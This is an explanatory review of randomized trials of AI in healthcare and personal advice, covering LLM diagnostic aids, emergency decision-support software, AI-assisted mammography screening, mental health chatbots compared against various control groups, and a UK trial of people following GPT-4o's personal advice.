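Researchers can avoid waiting for rare outcomes and slow recoveries by testing doctors on vignettes, but then they have no patients to follow up. The best-known early trial of this kind is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It compared doctors who had GPT-4 and their usual reference sources with doctors who had only the usual sources. A related 2025 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, made the same comparison for decisions about what to do next, such as which tests or treatments to order.

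In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested RaDaR, a model they built on a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and trained on rare disease cases. Doctors from 28 hospitals used internet search, either alone or with RaDaR.

| Trial | AI | Doctors | Difference in score with AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
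|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 50 | +2 (−4 to +8) |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | GPT-4 | 92 | +6.5 (+2.7 to +10.2) |
| Chen and colleagues, rare diseases | RaDaR | 76 who finished | +21.4 (+11.2 to +31.7) |

The diagnosis trial is famous mainly for a secondary result, that GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who could use it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have gained little from GPT-4 because they prompted it poorly or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. The trial did not test either explanation.

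The management trial shows a moderate benefit, but another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, notes that doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of their improvement could have come from thinking longer. In the rare-disease trial, the two groups took about the same time, so extra time cannot explain the much larger gain there.

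The size of that gain probably has more to do with how little the doctors knew beforehand. They diagnosed about 12% of the cases correctly without help, 28% with internet search, and 49% with both search and RaDaR. Few doctors have seen most rare diseases, so even the name of one they had not considered is useful. The cases in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial were more familiar, and doctors there already scored 74%, so they had less to gain. The trials also used different models and scoring, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

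GPT-4 is now several generations old. In April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reported in *Science* that a newer LLM outperformed doctors in every experiment, according to the abstract reproduced by Medical Brief. One experiment compared the model's and doctors' second opinions on real emergency patients. Good advice could therefore help more than it could in 2024, but these experiments did not measure how much doctors improved when they used the model.

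### Wrong advice and misplaced confidence

In the rare-disease trial, doctors with RaDaR were right much more often than doctors in the search-only group, but they were also more often confident when they were wrong. They reported high confidence in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% in the search-only group. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that about a third of all diagnoses with RaDaR were wrong and made with high confidence, compared with about a fifth without it.

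This could matter a great deal in practice, because a confident doctor may start treatment when an unsure one would order another test or refer the patient to a specialist. But Chen and colleagues describe the confidence analysis as exploratory, and doctors might be more cautious with real patients.

There is some evidence that clinicians in real clinics often follow harmful AI advice, at least in part. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had doctors review 1,469 visits to Penda clinics from July to September 2024. Officers were then using an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only on request. The reviewers judged that 115 of GPT-4o's responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Officers appeared to adopt 25 of these responses fully and 42 partly, or 58% in all. By comparison, they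 changed their notes in response to the AI in 38% of all visits.

By these numbers, officers adopted harmful advice more readily than good advice, which worries the researchers. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because in 37 of the harmful responses the AI had left out an important possible diagnosis, and an officer could "adopt" that omission just by not thinking of the diagnosis either. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of these officers would have made the same mistake without AI. Follow-up reviews found no patients who were harmed as a result.

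### From written cases to the emergency department

Software that suggests diagnoses existed before LLMs, and some of it did well on vignettes. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) tested one such program, Isabel Pro, in the DDX-BRO trial, reported in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*. They recruited 1,204 adults with complaints that are hard to diagnose, such as abdominal pain or fainting, at four Swiss emergency departments between June 2022 and June 2023. Each department alternated between periods of usual care and periods when doctors entered the patient's symptoms into the software and received a list of possible diagnoses.

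The main outcome was any sign within 14 days that the diagnosis might have been poor, meaning that the patient died, needed unscheduled care or unexpected intensive care, or received a different diagnosis. This happened to 18% of patients in each group (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). Doctors used the software for 519 of the 559 patients in the intervention group, so lack of use does not explain the null result.

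Hautz and colleagues give a convincing explanation for why success on vignettes did not carry over to real patients. Doctors read all the facts of a vignette at once and without interruption, but in an emergency department they look after several patients at a time and get their information piece by piece. If they never ask about a symptom, the software cannot use that information. In these hospitals a senior doctor also discussed every case before the patient left, so fewer mistakes remained for the software to catch.

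The outcome was also an imprecise measure of diagnosis. Independent doctors reviewed the full records of 50 patients who had one of these warning signs and found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in only 54%. Better diagnosis could not have helped most of the others. Fewer patients in the software group had their diagnosis changed (7% against 9%), but slightly more needed unscheduled care (12% against 11%), and neither difference was statistically significant. Combining these parts of the outcome could have hidden a small improvement in diagnosis.

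Isabel Pro is not an LLM, and a current LLM might give better suggestions. But those suggestions would still depend on what doctors had found out and entered.

One way to collect that information is to let patients talk to a chatbot before they see a doctor. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested P&P Care, a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini, with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. It asks people about their health problems and produces a report they can show a doctor. All participants used the chatbot. One group first got short lessons on how to use it, such as how to start a conversation, while the control group got none.

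Assessors read the conversations and rated how aware people were of their health needs. The average was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. This suggests that brief training helps people communicate with a chatbot, which may help with the problem of missing symptoms in the Oxford trial. However, the lessons had taught people to have the kind of conversation the assessors were rating, and the researchers did not check whether anyone got better care or recovered sooner. The trial also cannot show whether the chatbot is better than no chatbot, because it had no usual-care group. The researchers had wanted one, but primary care doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded.

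### Why breast screening is easier to study

The best outcome data on AI advice to clinicians come from breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

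The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew afterwards. With AI, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women (about 82 cancers), compared with 1.76 (about 93) without it. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

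The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI was not worse than standard reading by more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met that standard. The result is still valuable because radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

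Radiologists also detected a larger share of cancers at screening with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The improvement was in invasive cancers, not in early growths that have yet to spread into surrounding tissue, so there is less concern that the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Two years is too short to show whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

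Several features of screening let researchers measure an outcome that matters to patients. The AI looks for one disease, and a dangerous cancer that radiologists miss will usually grow until someone diagnoses it. In the Kenyan clinics, by contrast, patients came with dozens of conditions, and many would have recovered even with the wrong treatment. Swedish women are due for another screening after 18 months to two years, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains, so the programme already had a follow-up period.

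Researchers could also randomize individual women. The Kenyan researchers had to randomize officers, because officers who received AI advice for some patients would have applied it to others. A national programme also screens enough women for a trial more than ten times the size of the Kenyan one, but even that trial recorded fewer than 200 interval cancers, and the effect on them remained uncertain.

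### What systematic reviews find

Two systematic reviews from October 2026 looked for studies of AI advice to clinicians in routine primary care. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten published by the end of 2025. Some showed that AI can help doctors detect disease. In one trial, AI readings of heart tracings raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. But an AI marker for dementia risk led to more diagnoses only when patients also filled in a questionnaire. Only two of the ten were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. In one, on muscle and joint pain, a measure of physical function favoured usual care.

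*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found 11. The clearest improvements were in workflow, for well-defined tasks such as screening and referral. Effects on patients were limited and inconsistent. The two reviews don't independently confirm each other, because they share four studies, including both trials that measured outcomes important to patients. Jain and colleagues had "some concerns" about the quality of those two trials, while Naye and colleagues rated their risk of bias as high.

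The searches for both reviews ended too early to include the main Kenyan trial, and none of the ten systems that Jain and colleagues reviewed was a generative LLM. Naye and colleagues found no studies from outside high-income countries, and none that reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. The Kenyan trial provides both kinds of evidence and is larger than most of the earlier studies. Its result is the most favourable among the trials here that measured how primary care patients fared, but its estimate is still compatible with no benefit.

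## Do chatbots relieve depression and anxiety, and compared with what?

Depression and anxiety are easier to study than most of the complaints in the Kenyan clinics because they are common, tend to last for weeks, and have standard questionnaires. Dozens of randomized trials have tested chatbots for these problems, with control groups that got anything from nothing to weekly sessions with a psychologist. The choice of control group greatly affects the results.

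### What the scores mean

Most of these trials use two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of nine symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, has bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 works the same way with seven symptoms, so its total runs from 0 to 21. Researchers often treat a score of 10 or more on either scale as the clinical range.

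Kuta and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.7 on the GAD-7 as the smallest changes that matter to a patient. A PHQ-9 score improves by 3 points when someone who slept badly, felt tired and felt low nearly every day now has each of these problems on about half the days.

These thresholds describe one person's change, so they are only a rough guide to a difference between groups. An average benefit of 2 points could mean that everyone improved by a barely noticeable amount, or that a fifth of people improved by 10 points and the rest not at all.

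Scores also tend to fall without treatment. People join a trial when they feel bad, and researchers often admit only those who score above a cut-off, so many participants join at a time when their symptoms would have eased anyway. A drop in scores after treatment is therefore weak evidence that the treatment worked.

### Chatbots against a waitlist

The best-known result comes from Therabot, an LLM chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on material they wrote based on established psychotherapy methods. They recruited 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them unlimited access to the chatbot for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waitlist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression.

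That figure compares users with their own earlier scores, and people on the waitlist improved too. In the journal paper, Heinz and colleagues report that depression scores fell by about 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waitlist. The 3.5-point difference is still the largest in any trial covered here, and slightly above the threshold of 3.3.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), by Cachia and colleagues, reports a trial of Flourish, an app with a generative AI chatbot called Sunnie. The six-week trial, held in autumn 2024, assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use the app at least twice a week or to continue with whatever support their school already offered. According to the abstract, as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health*, students with the app reported more positive feelings, more resilience and less loneliness.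 Their mindfulness and general flourishing also declined less over the term. These results are worthwhile for an app meant to prevent problems, but they do not show that it relieves depression or anxiety.

Even compared with a waitlist, a chatbot may show little benefit. Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026), in *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, tested a version of Woebot, an older chatbot that mainly follows written scripts, with 267 women who had recently given birth, recruited from February 2023 to January 2024. Among the 97 women who had symptoms of depression at the start, scores on a shortened PHQ fell by 0.7 points after eight weeks with Woebot and did not change on the waitlist. Users were still quite satisfied, giving it a median rating of 26 out of 32. The trial was too small to settle whether Woebot helped, because the sponsor ended recruitment early, after 296 women had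 consented instead of the planned 450.

An even smaller trial, *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Researchers lost contact with 30 of the 76 patients, so this result is very uncertain. But these patients had already asked for treatment, so they may be more similar to the people who would use a chatbot while waiting for a therapist than volunteers who answered an advertisement are.

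### Chatbots against workbooks and children's books

Limbic, a mental health software company, tested its app Limbic Care against a PDF workbook with the same cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) exercises. CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The app combines an LLM with the company's own models, which suggest exercises suited to the user's problem. The researchers assigned 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to the app (322) or the workbook (218) for six weeks.

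People opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, while the control group opened the workbook 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes reading it. Yet depression scores fell by about the same amount, 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbook, but the workbook group had started about a point higher and so had more room to fall. After adjusting for starting scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in depression or anxiety.

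It is more likely that most of the improvement had little to do with the app or the workbook than that the two work equally well. Sixteen minutes of reading over six weeks is a very small dose of therapy, and everyone had raised scores when they joined. Without a third group that got nothing, the trial cannot separate the effect of the material from improvement that would have happened anyway.

The company gives more weight to the app's guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then recommends an exercise. People who completed more of these sessions had larger falls in anxiety. But only 30% of the app group completed even one, and because they chose to, they may have been more motivated or already improving. Anxiety and depression fell at similar rates in these users and in people who had read a reasonable amount of the workbook. The guided-session users did better only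 on a measure of how well people coped with work, home and social life.

Rosie, a chatbot that answers health questions from pregnant women and new mothers, was tested for longer. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results from *JAMA Network Open*. Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got the chatbot and half got a children's book every month.

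After 12 months, anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher with the chatbot (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96), and depression scores were 0.23 points lower (−1.05 to 0.59). These intervals rule out an average benefit close to the smallest that would matter to a patient. Emergency visits, postnatal check-ups and sleep did not differ significantly either.

This is a clear null result, but a strong control group probably doesn't explain it, since a monthly children's book doesn't treat depression. Rosie mainly gives health information, and the registry details in Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot* show that participants did not need to be distressed to join, so many would have had few symptoms to relieve. The trial is good evidence against expecting a general health chatbot to improve new mothers' mood, but much weaker evidence about a therapy chatbot for people who are depressed.

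### A therapy app against ChatGPT

An app with therapeutic training may help people because of that training, or simply because they write about their problems and get a sympathetic reply. Kuta and colleagues tested this by comparing ChatMind, an app that guides users towards small practical steps, with ordinary ChatGPT. Their 147 participants, recruited between November 2024 and February 2025, were adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, one group was to complete nine ChatMind sessions, and another was to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. A third group only filled in the questionnaires. The researchers did not follow participants up after the three weeks.

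Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than in the questionnaire-only group. Both differences were statistically significant, though the researchers had not planned the ChatGPT comparison. Neither app clearly improved anxiety, well-being, or scores on a second depression measure that also covers how much symptoms interfere with daily life.

ChatMind users ended up only 0.19 points lower on depression than ChatGPT users, with a confidence interval from −2.59 to 2.20. The therapy app showed no advantage, but the trial was too small to prove that the two are equivalent. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind users needed a promotional code and had to follow a fixed format. If ChatMind does provide better therapy, this lower use could have offset its advantage.

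In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found two older trials with students that make a similar comparison. Both tested MYLO, a scripted program that helps people think through a problem, against ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. MYLO did no better than ELIZA on depression or anxiety. The trials were published in 2014 and 2018 and provide little evidence about LLMs, but they suggest that it is harder for a chatbot to outperform a simple program that prompts people to talk about their problems than to outperform a waitlist.

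### Is a chatbot better than group therapy?

The most favourable headline result comes from an Israeli trial by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. They assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. Kai uses a fine-tuned LLM and draws on several kinds of therapy, and students reach it through WhatsApp or iMessage. The trial ran from April to October 2025, including a follow-up three months after treatment ended.

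At 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points lower than on the waitlist. These differences are almost identical, so group therapy evidently reduced anxiety no more than waiting did.

A second paper by the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), reports the scores on which this result is based. It covers 977 students. Shao and colleagues treat the two papers as reports of a single trial.

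| Group | Anxiety at the start | Anxiety at 12 weeks | Depression at the start | Depression at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points with Kai, and more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other two groups getting worse, which is unusual. In the Limbic trial, for example, people given a workbook they barely opened improved by about 3 points. The Israeli students were living through a stressful period that included the June 2025 war with Iran, so Kai may have protected them against rising anxiety more than it treated anxiety they already had. That would still be valuable, but the benefit may not carry over to calmer times.

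The therapy was a fairly weak comparison. Students met for 90 minutes a week in groups of about 20 led by a clinical psychologist, which would be about four and a half minutes per student if they shared the time equally. The sessions covered CBT, mindfulness, relaxation, gratitude exercises and several other methods. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, or about 15 hours.

Kai users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with the chatbot, or about 16 hours if they kept it up for all 12 weeks, so the two groups probably got similar amounts of time. But Kai was available at any hour, and its conversations with each student dealt only with that student's problems. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages could explain the difference in results. Licensed clinicians also reviewed conversations that the software flagged as risky and could contact the student.

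On depression, group therapy did better than the waitlist, and Kai's lead over group therapy was only 0.65 points, which was not significant under the strict threshold the researchers had set to allow for testing several outcomes. The trial supports the conclusion that Kai beat a large, once-a-week class on anxiety, but it did not compare Kai with one-to-one therapy. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes a second experiment that compares Kai with weekly individual counselling, which would be a much more demanding test.

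According to the registry, the investigators funded the trial themselves, but The Jerusalem Post reports that they carried it out in collaboration with Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. As precautions, an assistant with no ties to the company carried out the randomization, and the data analysts did not know which group was which.

The registration is less reassuring because it dates from 12 May 2025, about a month after the researchers say they began collecting data. It also lists substance use as a main outcome, but the *JAMA Network Open* abstract does not.

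### Does the benefit shrink as the comparison gets stronger?

The table below orders the trials that report comparable scores by what the control group got. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms with the chatbot. The Limbic figures are simple differences in average change, and the Woebot figure covers only women who had symptoms at the start.

| Control group got | Chatbot | Measured after | Difference in depression, in points | Difference in anxiety, in points |
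|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Therabot | 4 weeks | −3.5 | Different scale |
| Waitlist | Woebot | 8 weeks | −0.7 | Not compared here |
| Waitlist | Kai | 12 weeks | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Questionnaires only | ChatMind | 3 weeks | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| Questionnaires only | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Monthly children's books | Rosie | 12 months | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| CBT workbook | Limbic Care | 6 weeks | −0.2 | +0.8 |
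| ChatGPT | ChatMind | 3 weeks | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Group therapy | Kai | 12 weeks | −0.7 | −2.2 |

For depression, chatbots mostly did 2 to 3.5 points better than no treatment and less than 1 point better than any other comparison. For anxiety, Kai's result against group therapy does not fit this pattern. The therapy did not reduce anxiety, so it was a weak comparison for that symptom even though it was an active treatment.

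Much of this pattern could come from other differences between the trials, including their participants, chatbots and length. Comparisons within a single trial give the clearest evidence. ChatMind's advantage on depression was 2.7 points over questionnaires but 0.2 points over ChatGPT, with the same app, recruitment and timing. This suggests that general features of talking to a chatbot matter more than its therapeutic method, but the evidence is from one small trial with wide confidence intervals.

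Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, only partly agree. Shao and colleagues grouped trials in university students, published up to August 2026, by what the chatbot was compared with. Compared with a waitlist or light-touch materials, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.56) and anxiety by 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60). They found no reliable benefit over another chatbot, but they could combine only two trials for that comparison, both of MYLO against ELIZA. They rate the evidence as low-certainty for the first comparison and very low for the second.

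*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, by contrast, found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.53 standard deviations in five trials that compared them with books, but by only 0.19 in three trials that compared them with a waitlist. The analysis found no significant benefit in two trials that compared them with conventional care. If a book were always a stronger comparison than a waitlist, the benefit should have been smaller in the trials that used books.

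Each group has so few trials that differences in their chatbots and participants could easily explain the reversal. Researchers may also be wrong to assume that people read the books. Participants who learn they will get a book while others get a chatbot may be disappointed, which could affect how they rate their mood.

The larger analysis, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), covers 29 trials with adults who had symptoms at the start. CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.55 standard deviations at the end of treatment and by 0.32 at the last follow-up. They reduced anxiety by 0.26 and 0.19, though the follow-up result was not statistically significant. The benefit also seems to shrink with time. Results varied so much between trials that Gong and colleagues estimate the true effect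 on depression in a new trial could plausibly range from a very large benefit to slight harm.

For people who would otherwise get no treatment, a waitlist is still the right comparison, and chatbots often relieve symptoms modestly more than a waitlist does, for a few weeks. The trials give much less reason to pay for a specialised app when a free chatbot or a workbook is available.

### Self-reports, dropout and safety

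In all these trials, participants rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in. People who have confided in a chatbot for a month may want to believe it helped, and people on a waitlist may put off seeking other help. Shao and colleagues point out that hope, novelty and extra attention can also increase the apparent benefit over a waitlist. These biases should be smaller when both groups use a chatbot, which is another reason to take the ChatGPT comparison seriously.

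Dropout can distort the results further if people leave because the chatbot isn't helping. In the Kai trial, only 64% of students completed the three-month follow-up. Kuta and colleagues write that 64% of the ChatMind group completed the final survey, but their table lists 66% of the same group as dropouts. In the Limbic trial, about 83% of both groups answered the last survey. But the researchers excluded 12 people in the workbook group who had used the app on their own, so the analysis does not strictly compare the groups as assigned.

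The people who made the chatbots also ran many of the trials. Limbic funded its own trial, and several of the researchers are employees who own shares in the company. Woebot Health employees co-wrote the Woebot paper. Barbora Kuta worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app, although researchers outside the company analysed the data. These conflicts of interest are most worrying when the result favours the product. Kuta's finding that ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT is somewhat more credible because the company had nothing to gain from it.

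The trials report few safety problems. In the Limbic trial, 37% of people with the app and 38% with the workbook reported an adverse event, which could be anything from a fall to stress at work. No serious event was related to the app or the workbook. Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents. But if no such event occurs among 322 app users, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, which would be alarming in a product with millions of users.

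The trials also kept out many of the people most at risk. The Limbic trial excluded anyone who reported a risk of self-harm, the Woebot trial excluded women with suicidal thoughts in the past year, and the Kai trial excluded acutely suicidal students. Several of the chatbots had safeguards that a general chatbot may lack. Therabot showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected suicidal thoughts, and Kai had clinicians available. The results therefore cannot show that someone in crisis can safely rely on a chatbot alone.

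### Loneliness and dependence in everyday use

Even if a chatbot improves mood for a few weeks, people might come to depend on it or see less of their friends. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested this in a four-week trial of everyday chatbot use with 981 adults (Fang et al., 2025). Participants used a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

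In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the randomly assigned voice or topic had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version described some small differences, such as slightly more loneliness after personal conversations. The trial can't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one, because every group used one, as *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out.

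The result that attracted the most attention is a correlation between heavier use and worse outcomes. At the end, participants who had chosen to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavy use might have caused this, but lonely people might also have used the chatbot more. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use above the daily minimum, so randomization does not help decide between these explanations.

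Other trials show that such correlations are unreliable. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students wrote about twice as much to the chatbot as the least lonely, and students who sent more messages had larger falls in anxiety. In the Rosie trial, heavier users reported more anxiety but also longer sleep. Heavy use may relieve anxiety in Israeli students and worsen it in American mothers, but it is at least as likely that different people had different reasons for coming back to the chatbot. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use a chatbot and include a group that doesn't use one.

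## What happens when people follow a chatbot's personal advice?

People also bring chatbots non-medical problems, such as a stalled career or a difficult parent. The largest trial of such advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 UK adults one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o in early July 2025 and questioned them again two to three weeks later. The sample broadly matched the UK census, and about 95% of participants came back, an unusually high rate for an online trial.

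### One adviser in eight versions

Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they slept badly or felt overdue for promotion. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 256 people. In eight groups, participants discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o. Its instructions varied in three ways, and each group got a different combination.

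| Feature | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | GPT-4o had a brief instruction to keep the user safe | It also had to stick to evidence-based advice, check for risks and refer people to experts |
| Actionability | It could give any kind of advice, like a good friend | It had to suggest specific steps, like a skilled counsellor or doctor |
| Personal information | It knew the topic and the user's answer about it | It also had the user's demographic details and questionnaire scores |

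This design let the researchers test each feature on everyone in the advice groups, with about a thousand people on each side.

The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. A friendly conversation on any topic might lift someone's mood, and comparing the other groups with this one removes that effect. But GPT-4o gave advice about hobbies too, about 0.4 pieces per exchange. Because every group talked to a chatbot, the trial compares two kinds of conversation and cannot show whether either is better than no conversation.

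### What "following the advice" means

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Giving GPT-4o personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The instructions about safety and specific steps made no clear difference.

GPT-4o rated the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed the advice even when the stakes were high. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed it, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

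Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not rely less on AI advice when the stakes are higher, and that developers therefore need to provide strong safeguards. The evidence for the claim about reliance is weak. The trial estimated lower compliance at higher stakes, with an interval that only just included zero, and most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues. To find out whether people rely on a chatbot appropriately, researchers would also need to see how people respond to bad advice, but this trial removed most of the bad advice.

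A second model, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on professionals' ratings, checked every message and made GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged messages, they judged that 0.09% of all messages might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. These low numbers are reassuring for everyday questions, but they exclude any harmful messages the filter missed, and the professionals often disagreed about what was harmful. Ordinary ChatGPT users did not have this filter. The trial also tested only one chatbot model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in one country.

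The 75.6% is also self-reported. If GPT-4o told someone to go to bed earlier, they might say they followed the advice after one early night, or they might have already planned to go to bed earlier. Participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The strongest predictor of following the advice was intending to follow it at the end of the conversation, which would make sense if people mostly did what already appealed to them. But people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so the conversations probably did more than confirm existing plans.

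By a slightly different count, people followed advice about health more often (73.0%) than advice about careers (64.8%). Two or three weeks may be too short to act on much career advice.

### No lasting gain in well-being

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single well-being score. One unit is roughly one standard deviation. The table shows differences in how much this score changed from before the conversation, with 95% intervals.

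| Comparison | Just after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with personal information against hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Advice groups: people who followed the advice against those who did not | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Hobby group: people who followed the advice against those who did not | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

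People who had just discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had just discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny average benefit over the hobby conversation. The advice does not seem to have harmed a subset of people either, because the share whose depression or anxiety scores got clearly worse was about 6% to 8% in every group.

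Within the advice groups, people whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 higher at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not (0.01 to 0.08). They probably didn't do better because they followed more advice, since the personal information led only about four more people in every hundred to follow it. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested several features at two points in time. They argue that their Bayesian method removes the need to correct for this, but its starting assumptions were too loose to give much protection. Even if the gain is real, it only brought people level with the hobby group.

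Personalisation can also put people off at first. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. After the first day, people with either of two personalised versions were less willing to take its advice than people with an ordinary version, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. One of those versions personalised its answers using earlier conversations, but there were none on the first day, so the difference probably came from its instructions to personalise rather than anything it knew about the user. The gap narrowed over the five days. The two findings are compatible because people in the UK trial reported weeks later what they had done.

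### Why the followers' gains are not evidence for the advice

People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, by 0.11 standard deviations at the follow-up. The advice may not have caused this difference, because the researchers randomly assigned only the conversations, not whether people followed the advice. As with the guided sessions in the Limbic trial, the people who chose to follow it may have been more motivated or already improving.

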